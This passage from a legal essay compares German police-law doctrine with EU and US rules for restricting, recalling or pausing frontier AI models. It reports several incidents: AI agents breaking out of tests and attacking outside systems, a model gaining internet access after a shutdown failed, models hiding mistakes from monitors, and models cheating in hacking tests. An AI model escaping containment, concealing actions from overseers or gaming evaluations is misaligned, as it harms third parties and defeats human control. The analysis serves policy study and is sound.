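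A trigger based on expected harm would in principle stay relevant longest, because a limit on harm remains meaningful when the technology changes. But a developer could not tell in advance whether the rule applied to its model, and an official could change the answer by changing one assumption. Expected harm is more useful for deciding where to set a capability threshold and for revising it when incident data come in.

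### How the EU classifies models

The AI Act combines compute with capability. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. Under the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to interests such as health, public security and fundamental rights. Harm can be reasonably foreseeable without being probable enough to count as an abstract danger, so in police law terms the Act's class of systemic-risk models rests only on a risk.

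Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, so it can include a distilled model trained with less compute. The Commission must amend the thresholds when technical progress makes them outdated.

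*Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The developer can then try to show that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the Commission rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, and the model stays in the class. When the Commission itself has designated a model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

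Maldonado approves of the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities because it compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, which keeps the number of covered models small. The drawback for preventing harm is that a model that can break into hospital networks keeps that ability when a better model appears. It becomes less dangerous only if hospitals repair the flaws it exploits, so an authority should check whether they have before lifting the duties that apply to the older model.

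### From an alert to a recall

The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, its department for general-purpose models. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the Office an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Despite the word "concrete", this threshold is what police law calls a suspicion. The alert has to state facts and reasons, and it lets the Commission use its powers to assess the matter.

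The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and *Article 92* allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access may include the weights and everything the developer's employees can use. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal how officials are testing the model. The Next Web reported that the AI Office had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and these powers address that problem.

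Article 93 contains the strongest measures. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission may request that the developer reduce that risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no separate standard of evidence for these harsher measures, only the general condition that they be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably read a stricter standard into "necessary", since a recall burdens the developer and its customers far more than an extra filter does.

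| What the Commission needs | What it can do or require | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports | Risk |
| Reason to suspect a concrete identifiable risk | Requests for information, evaluation | Suspicion of danger |
| Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Further mitigation | Strong suspicion or concrete danger |
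| A measure that is necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None stated, though concrete danger fits best |
| Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act | Interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | Suspicion or concrete danger |

The interim measures in the last row come from the implementing regulation of July 2026. They are quick because they require only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, but they do not help against a developer that has followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. A developer could also object that the Act authorised the Commission to settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures, and that a power to block a product is more than a detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

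Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers end with fines. The text of Article 93 contradicts the first claim. The second is closer to the truth, because the article provides for requests and the main sanction for ignoring one is a fine. Scannell also said that a restricted model may remain available on the internet, which is a serious objection when the model's weights have been published.

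### Models that escaped before release

The Commission's first major cases concern harm that occurred before release. In one, OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, and in the other, which Anthropic disclosed at the end of July, Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that Brussels had learned of the first incident from a corporate blog.

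*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and was preparing formal proceedings that could open in December or January. Fines could reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

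Whether the Act applies at all is in dispute. It exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in the real world. The companies' best argument is that these were unreleased models in what was meant to be a closed test. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's stated subject is rules for "the placing on the market" of general-purpose models, which supports their argument.

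The argument against them begins with the exception for real-world testing. Once an agent attacks somebody else's computers, the test is no longer confined to a laboratory, even if its designers meant it to be. The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. The duty to notify before training ends also supports this argument, because it shows that the Act can apply to a model before release. But a duty to notify is much narrower than a duty to contain, and a court might hesitate to impose a large fine based on such an uncertain reading.

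Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks case-by-case decisions give too little legal certainty. If the exemption covers escaped models, he wants the Act updated. Updating it would be sensible even if the Commission wins, because the harm can begin as soon as a capable model exists inside a company. A rule that takes effect only when a model goes on the market would apply too late, however well the capability threshold was drafted.

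### Three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now use nearly the same thresholds. According to Maldonado, they define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and apply the strictest duties to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's act originally covered distilled models and had a threshold based on the cost of compute, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's wording.

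The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the paperwork. It has little to do with danger, since a small developer's model can be as capable as a large developer's.

The laws target "catastrophic risk", which Anterola and colleagues summarise as a risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability. The laws largely leave developers to set the probability at which they must act in their own frameworks. In Illinois, for example, the framework must address the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and the measures it takes in response, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

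Such a law makes a developer's promises enforceable but doesn't ensure that they are good. Anterola and colleagues note that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared minimum standard. A company with a strict and precise framework therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that promises little, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

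Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies do. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and requires yearly audits by independent outsiders from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes two further duties. Large developers must normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois is thus clearer than the EU on harm before release.

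None of this lets a state stop a release. In California the fine is up to $1 million per violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes civil penalties in New York and Illinois of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and mentions no power for an agency to block a model. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of revenue, a fifth of the EU's maximum rate, and for the largest companies it is trivial. Illinois requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, but not to wait for approval. A state that considered a release dangerous would need some other legal basis to prevent it.

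### Is compute to models what breed was to dogs?

In the dog cases of 2002, the Federal Administrative Court rejected breed as a trigger because nobody could show that it caused attacks. A developer could make the same complaint about compute, since the number of operations does not itself cause hacking. In both cases, legislators chose a feature that is easy to check over the one that causes the harm.

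Compute has better evidence behind it than breed did, at least as a sign of ability. Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, more training compute generally produces a more capable model, and evaluators can test whether a particular ability follows. A recital of the AI Act, published by Mishcon de Reya, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk. But compute becomes a weaker predictor of capability as methods change, and a capable model may still never harm anyone. Banning every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would require evidence that such models, as a class, will probably cause serious harm, which the number of operations cannot provide.

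The best defense of a compute threshold is that a rough proxy can justify a light duty even though it cannot justify a ban. The 2002 judgment accepted that a suspicion might at most justify requiring owners to have their dogs tested. Suppose 200 models cross a compute threshold and 10 of them are dangerous. If reporting and testing cost $1 million per model, the total is $200 million, or $20 million for each dangerous model that testing might find. If the rule instead delayed every model at a cost of $500 million each, the delays would cost $95 billion for the 190 harmless models alone.

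The German court also required restrictions to end once a dog passed its test. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer whose model does well in tests keeps its duties unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. A legislature may choose this as a precaution, but the comparison with a simple test does less to justify the duties the longer they last and the more they cost. The rebuttal is therefore important, and the Commission would weaken its case for the compute threshold if it never accepted one.

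A rule that selects models for testing by compute alone would miss small models with dangerous abilities. A legislator can cover them by adding a second way to bring a model under the rule, such as the EU's power of designation, and by requiring developers to report any dangerous ability they find, whatever the model's size. Restrictions on a particular model should depend on its test results and on who can use it, because once the model has been tested, the authority no longer needs compute as a proxy for danger.

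## Finding who has the power to restrict

In 2002 Germany's Federal Administrative Court rejected Lower Saxony's rules on dangerous dog breeds because experts disagreed about whether breed caused attacks. In March 2004 the experts still disagreed, but the Federal Constitutional Court upheld a nationwide import ban on four breeds. Lower Saxony's executive had made its rules under a general power to avert danger, whereas the federal parliament had passed the import ban as a statute.

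The results differed because the general clause covers only dangers. Acting on a suspicion or a risk means restricting people because of a harm that may never happen, and German constitutional law reserves such decisions for parliament, which debates in public and answers to voters. Knowledge of dogs had little to do with it, since a ministry usually has more experts than a parliament. Parliament can delegate the details to the executive, but Article 80 of the constitution requires the statute to set the content, purpose and extent of any power to issue ordinances. A single sentence allowing a minister to restrict "risky AI" would probably fail that requirement.

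Suppose evaluators find that several frontier models hide mistakes from their supervisors, and specialists disagree about whether this could ever lead to loss of control. An authority that has only the general clause can't suspend the models on that evidence, but Parliament could use it to require every developer to test its models in sealed environments.

### An insulin factory without a statute

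In the 1980s the chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt with genetically modified bacteria. Germany had no statute on genetic engineering, so the authorities approved the plant under the law on industrial emissions. Neighbours objected, and on 6 November 1989 the Higher Administrative Court in Kassel stopped the project in interim proceedings. It held that nobody could build or run such a plant until parliament had expressly permitted the technology.

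The judges relied on the state's duty to protect life and health, and on the Kalkar decision, which had left the basic choice about nuclear energy to parliament. Hoechst lost because no statute allowed its factory, whereas the Berlin landowner in the Kreuzberg judgment had won because no statute restricted his building.

Many German constitutional lawyers rejected this reasoning. Under the constitution, the state needs a statute to restrict what citizens and companies do. The duty to protect life binds the state, so they argued that a court could not use it to impose a ban on a private company. Parliament passed a Genetic Engineering Act in 1990, which made the question less urgent, but the insulin plant did not open until 1998.

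The Kassel rule, applied to AI, would have prohibited training frontier models until a parliament approved it. Some campaigners would welcome that. But someone would first have to decide which new technologies need approval, and by the Kassel court's logic that decision also belongs to parliament.

### Statutes based on disputed evidence

In 2004 the Constitutional Court upheld the import ban on pit bulls, American Staffordshire terriers, Staffordshire bull terriers and bull terriers. The judges accepted that breed alone does not make a dog dangerous, but found it enough that there were signs that dogs of these breeds could become dangerous in combination with other factors, such as their training and owner. A court may overrule parliament's assessment only if that assessment is plainly wrong.

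In return, parliament had to monitor how often the listed breeds and other dogs attacked people, and change the law if its assumptions proved false. But the court set no deadline, and the duty has little force unless somebody brings a new case. Schleswig-Holstein dropped its own breed list in 2016 and Thuringia in 2018, but the federal import ban remains.

The court also struck down a federal breeding ban and a criminal provision, because the federal parliament had no power to enact them. So even a parliament has to check that it has the power to legislate on a subject. In Europe, much of the power to restrict AI now lies with the EU legislature, because the AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions.

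The Constitutional Court went further on 24 November 2010, when it upheld all the federal rules on genetically modified crops that the state of Saxony-Anhalt had challenged. The rules created a public register of fields, required growers to prevent the crops from spreading, and made growers liable to neighbours even if nobody could tell whose pollen had caused the loss. The court reasoned that genetic engineering alters the basic structures of life, that its effects may be impossible to reverse, and that scientists had not settled its long-term consequences. The legislature therefore had a special duty of care and could regulate without empirical proof that modified organisms were harmful.

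Critics say the judgment gave the legislature too much discretion. By then, farmers had grown genetically modified crops commercially for more than a decade. In December 2010 the European Commission published a review of more than 130 research projects, which found that these crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. If parliament doesn't have to show harm before imposing a restriction, and years without harm don't weaken the case for it later, it is hard to see what evidence could ever justify lifting it.

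This is a serious objection to a ban, but Saxony-Anhalt was challenging milder rules, and part of the harm was not in dispute. A farmer whose crop picks up modified pollen may be unable to sell it as free of genetic engineering, even if the crop is safe to eat. The court still examined whether the rules were proportionate. Its judgment is therefore good authority for registers, containment duties and liability rules for AI developers, but much weaker authority for suspending a model for years. EU legislation must also meet the *Pfizer* standard, which excludes purely hypothetical risks.

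### What American agencies can do without Congress

American federal agencies have no general clause. Each has only the powers that Congress has given it, and the Supreme Court has become strict about how far old statutes extend. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the CDC banned evictions in most of the country under a 1944 statute that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In August 2021 the Court ended the ban, saying that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. The Court named this principle the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where it denied the EPA the power to shift electricity generation away from coal.

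A licensing scheme for frontier models would probably raise a major question too. The agency running it would decide whether some of the country's most valuable companies could sell their main product, and Congress has never clearly given an agency that power. The Court also counts it against an agency when Congress has repeatedly considered and not adopted a similar scheme.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that Congress would have to pass a new statute to establish "approval regulation", under which a developer would need permission before training a model, publishing its weights or offering customers access. Their examples are the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors, all of which work under statutes written for the purpose.

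In her dissent in *West Virginia*, Justice Kagan objected that Congress often uses broad language deliberately, because it knows it cannot foresee every problem. The argument fits AI well, but the majority was not persuaded by it.

Another decision limits what agencies can do by interpreting statutes. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They still defer more to agencies on questions of fact. If Congress allowed an agency to act on an "imminent" AI risk, judges would decide what "imminent" means, and the agency would judge whether test results show such a risk.

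Under the German general clause, an authority's power to act depends mainly on how well it can support its forecast. Under the American major questions doctrine, courts consider how large the decision is and whether Congress authorised it. An American agency may therefore lack the power to act even when it has excellent evidence of a danger. If a statute clearly gives it that power, it can sometimes act on a mere risk.

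Mark and Scher support approval regulation but doubt that ordinary procedure is fast enough. To make a rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, collect comments and answer them, and companies can then sue. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. Critics of licensing argue that an approval agency also needs a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Aviation regulators have decades of accidents and engineering standards to guide them, but evaluators do not yet have an agreed method for assessing the risk of loss of control.

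### When stopping a model restrains speech

Even a clear statute must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication, because it keeps the public from ever judging the speech.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. A judge halted publication on 15 June, and on 30 June the Supreme Court lifted the ban by six votes to three. The majority agreed only on a short opinion holding that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban. Justice Stewart wrote separately that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers often treat his words as the Court's test, although only Justice White joined him. Justice Marshall stressed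 that Congress had declined to give the executive the power it claimed, so the courts should not supply it.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which allowed it to seek an order against the disclosure of restricted nuclear data. A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. Judge Robert Warren did not think the article would enable a reader to build a bomb, but he thought it might help a country get one sooner. He weighed the injury to free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the risk that wrongly letting it publish might contribute to nuclear annihilation.

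Warren issued a preliminary injunction in March. In September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled. The decision is therefore weak authority. It also concerned a weapon that everyone knew was real, so it gives less support for stopping publication over a catastrophe that may be impossible.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set further requirements for licensing systems. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure gave the censors too much control. Under the ruling, censors must carry the burden of proof and, within a short fixed period, either issue a licence or go to court.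 Any restraint before the judge rules must be brief, and the judge must decide promptly.

Mark and Scher apply these cases to different restrictions on AI. If officials classified AI research as secret, they would face the strict standard of the Pentagon Papers case. Requiring a licence for models would be an administrative restraint, which Mark and Scher think courts would probably permit if the procedure were sound. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and what people write with its help, but not its weights.

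Their argument about weights is the most open to attack. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program he had written. Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they write that the appeals court rejected the idea that object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, is speech. In 1999 the judges decided in Bernstein's favour on source code, the version that programmers read, and expressly gave no opinion on object code. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

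Whether people can read a file is also a poor test of First Amendment protection, which covers digital films even though nobody can read the numbers that encode them. An appeals court took a better approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that computer programs can be protected speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The judges applied a more lenient standard because the order targeted what the program did.

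Lawyers also disagree about whether the Constitution should protect AI outputs as speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it should, mainly because users have a right to speak and to receive information. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that developers do not choose or endorse a model's text, so it does not express anyone's message. Early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

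The reason for a restriction may matter more than how courts classify the file. If the government stops an agent that breaks into computer networks, it is responding to something the agent does and can rely on *Corley*. A restriction is harder to defend when a model's only dangerous ability is explaining how to grow a pathogen, because the government is then objecting to information. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit systems do not need all the *Freedman* safeguards, though they still need clear standards that a court can apply.

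### The bills that would create a power to stop a model

On 23 July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give federal officials an express power to stop a model. The more detailed one, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power would cover internal use, it would avoid the gap in European law over models that cause harm before release.

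The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm from a single incident. The harm must be on the same scale as in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The model must have helped with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

This wording is broader than it looks, because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm. A model that might contribute to a disaster in ten years already poses a risk today, so on a literal reading that risk is imminent. The bill also sets no minimum probability beyond "foreseeable and material". The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) repeats the definition without settling how soon the harm must be expected. Congress may authorise action on a risk, but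 it should do so openly. After *Loper Bright*, judges would have to decide what Congress meant, and they might well read "imminent" more strictly.

The procedure is drafted more carefully than the definition. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. Unless there was no time, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. The developer could then demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence and disclose the information behind the order. A final order would require written findings and lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. Licensed outside auditors of the largest developers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

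Court review is the bill's weakest safeguard. No judge could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except in a challenge to the law itself. The bar on publishing the Pentagon Papers lasted 15 days, including the time the Supreme Court took to decide the case. A developer might wait three times as long before it could challenge an order in court. If a court treated the model as protected speech, this delay would probably conflict with *Freedman*.

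The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their models down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident". The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text would not allow a shutdown order based on a dangerous ability alone.

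Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. An incident is also covered if a model conceals an action from a monitoring system or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is hurt. Read literally, the definition could cover a model that cheats in ordinary use as models have in AISI's hacking tests. The order would only have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the Secretary would not have to predict any further harm.

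| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident outside structured testing |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations, released or not | Over $100 million of computing power, offered to others by a company earning at least $500 million from the technology |
| Length of an order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit stated |
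| Review by the Secretary | Within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Within five days of a petition |
| Highest civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

The two triggers produce nearly opposite results. If evaluators showed that a new model could shut down hospital networks, the Secretary of Commerce might act under the FRONTIER Act, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident before acting under the Kill Switch Act. If a widely used model hid a trivial error from its monitor, the Kill Switch Act could apply, but the FRONTIER Act would not. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report every escape but reserves its emergency power for much graver risks.

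The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes Lieu and Moran's bill as a response to the attack by OpenAI's agent. The bill might not have covered that attack, because it began in a test. The government could argue that testing ends once an agent leaves its controlled environment, as the European Commission might under the AI Act, but the drafters could settle the question by adding one sentence. The Next Web also notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A government can use the power to shut down a company's main product for political ends, which is a good reason to insist on a precise trigger and early access to a court.

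Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a related complaint about proposals that California and members of Congress put forward in November. It argues that lawmakers assume somebody will recognise an imminent catastrophe, but haven't settled what evidence would show one or whether the shutdown procedure works. Legislators could address this by specifying which test results count as evidence and requiring regular shutdown drills.

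Congress could also keep more of the decision for itself. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems covered but require Congress to approve it by joint resolution. That would leave little doubt about who had authorised the change, but the definition could go out of date while Congress debated it.

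Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. In August, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote and for new rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-August, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. Three House members published an outline for another bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

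Without such a law, federal officials who want to stop a model must look for authority in statutes written for other purposes, such as export controls. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed the procedure. But the procedure is required only if that risk is a substantial reason for the order, so an administration might avoid it by giving a different reason, such as keeping the model away from foreign users.

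## Choosing, reviewing and lifting a restriction

When an authority has found a danger and has the legal power to act, German courts test its choice of measure for proportionality. The measure must help to avert the harm, impose a burden that is reasonable in view of that harm, and be no harsher than necessary. A town cannot make an owner fell a hollow oak, for example, if a steel cable would secure its crown just as well. Bavaria's police act lets the person affected propose a different means, which the authority must accept if it works equally well and does not burden the public more. A developer facing a ban on a model could offer to block all hacking requests instead, but would have to show that the block works.

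### A ladder of measures

The table lists restrictions on a frontier model from mildest to harshest, with the weakest finding that could normally support each one if a statute grants the power to impose it.

| Measure | Finding that could support it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | Risk | Staff time, computing power, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Limits on who has access | Suspicion for some weeks, danger for longer | Excluded users, including defenders |
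| Staged release | Suspicion, if tests decide when the next stage begins | Lost revenue, and an advantage for early users |
| Delay of the whole release | Suspicion of grave harm for some weeks, danger for longer | All the model's benefits during the delay |
| Withdrawal | Concrete danger | Disruption for customers who already depend on the model |
| Ban on training | Abstract danger, or risk if the legislature expressly accepts the cost | The benefits of every model that nobody builds |

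Even the lowest rung, a reporting duty, can be expensive. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring system OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. For a company that spends $1 billion on computing power for such work, that is about $200 million more, though losing the model would cost it much more.

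Access limits and staged release both require someone to choose the trusted users. Large companies and security firms are easy to vet, but a small hospital with two technicians may have to wait even though it needs the help more. Withdrawing a model, which the European Commission can request under the AI Act, mainly hurts customers who have built products on it. They may have done nothing wrong and had no chance to prepare.

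A ban on training, unlike the other measures, prevents some of the research that could show whether the ban is still necessary, because evaluators cannot test a model that nobody has trained. If only a model's release is delayed, they can still test it and may find that the fear was exaggerated.

The ranking of measures from mildest to harshest is only approximate, because the burden of a measure depends as much on its length as on its type. Withdrawing a model for two days can burden people less than restricting access to it for two years. Proportionality also does not require an authority to start with the mildest measure and wait for each one to fail. The authority can go straight to a harsher measure if it has good reasons to think the milder ones would not work.

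### What a suspicion permits

The inspector who closes a path because of an unidentified fungus should not also have the oak cut down, because that is irreversible and she is still investigating. The closure should last only as long as the laboratory needs to examine a sample. Likewise, an authority that suspects a model has a dangerous ability should say what it wants to find out, who will test the model and when the result is due. Without a question that tests can answer, there is no clear point at which to end a provisional restriction.

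OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for itself. According to Fortune (2026), an automated monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation. Pausing under uncertainty is sensible here because stopping a run for a few hours does little harm. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company had also slowed work on its Astra model in early August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A company can restrict itself on so little evidence without the legal power a state would need to restrict it.

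The rule for suspicions assumes that the authority can still act once it has the results, which isn't true for a model whose weights the developer wants to publish. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, it will cause $500 million of damage in each month that people can use it, and $20 billion over its lifetime. A month of tests would reveal the ability nine times out of ten, and delaying the release for that month would cost $300 million.

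If the developer hosts the model, evaluators can test it while customers use it, and the developer can switch it off if the result is bad. A delay would then prevent only the first month's damage. The expected saving is $50 million (10 per cent of $500 million), a sixth of what the delay costs. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them after a bad result. Testing first then has an expected saving of $1.8 billion (10 per cent × 90 per cent × $20 billion), six times the cost of the delay.

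The evidence is the same in both cases, but a decision to allow the release is provisional in only one of them. A delay is provisional, since the developer can still publish a month later. This is a good argument for a statute that lets an authority hold back weights during a fixed testing period. An authority with only the general clause would still lack that power, as in the dog cases.

The power to extend a restriction for further testing is easy to abuse, because an authority can always think of one more test. Three or four extensions would amount to a ban without anyone having found a danger. Holding back one model also achieves less as time passes, because open-weight models have recently taken only four to seven months to match the hacking ability of closed ones.

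### Who must act when somebody else does the harm

Under police law, authorities first look for the person responsible for the danger. That can be someone whose conduct causes it or someone who controls a dangerous thing, such as the owner of the hollow oak. When an AI agent breaks out of a test and attacks another company, no other wrongdoer is involved, and the developer is responsible on both grounds because it ran the test and controls the system.

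Responsibility for misuse is harder to assign because many people contribute to a crime in some way, including the manufacturer of a burglar's crowbar. German courts therefore ask whose conduct directly crosses the threshold of danger. This is normally the criminal, and the authority has to act against him first. For a hosted model, that means having his account closed.

A disputed exception covers the *Zweckveranlasser*, roughly a person who deliberately creates the occasion for somebody else's wrongdoing. In the textbook example, a shopkeeper's spectacular window display attracts a crowd that blocks the street. The police can order him to take the display down, even though it is the crowd that obstructs traffic. Some lawyers apply the exception only if he wanted the disturbance or at least accepted it. Others apply it whenever the disturbance is the typical and foreseeable result of what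 he did.

Critics reply that this makes people responsible for what others freely choose to do. The problem is clearest with demonstrations. If a peaceful march provokes violent opponents, the police must normally protect the march and restrain the opponents, because otherwise anyone could silence a speaker by threatening a riot.

Both versions of the exception cover a developer who advertises a model for breaking into other people's networks, or who learns that a criminal group uses its service and keeps selling to it. Neither covers a developer who offers a general-purpose model with working safeguards, even if somebody eventually gets around them. The two versions differ when a developer publishes the weights of a model that can carry out severe attacks by itself. The developer may hope for peaceful uses, but misuse is foreseeable, and nobody can close criminals' accounts once the weights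 are public. The foreseeability test gives the better result here because the developer is the last person who can prevent the harm and can do so only before publication.

The police can also order an uninvolved person to help, but only if serious harm is imminent and neither the responsible person nor the authority can avert it in time. For example, they might order a data centre's operator to cut off a customer's runaway agent when the customer does not answer. The state must compensate the uninvolved person. A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by imposing duties directly on developers, so that an authority need not first decide who caused the danger.

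### Three pauses by developers

In the autumn of 2026, three companies held back models without a public order to do so.

| | Trigger | Length | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | Validated repairs and further attempts to break out |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Strong hacking abilities and unfinished safeguards | 30 September to 13 October | Stronger safeguards, with no published pass mark |
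| Anthropic, a new frontier model | Safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | Six weeks from 30 November, possibly longer | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress by January |

OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI thus stopped the activity that had caused the problem without interrupting service to unrelated customers, as a proportionate order would have done.

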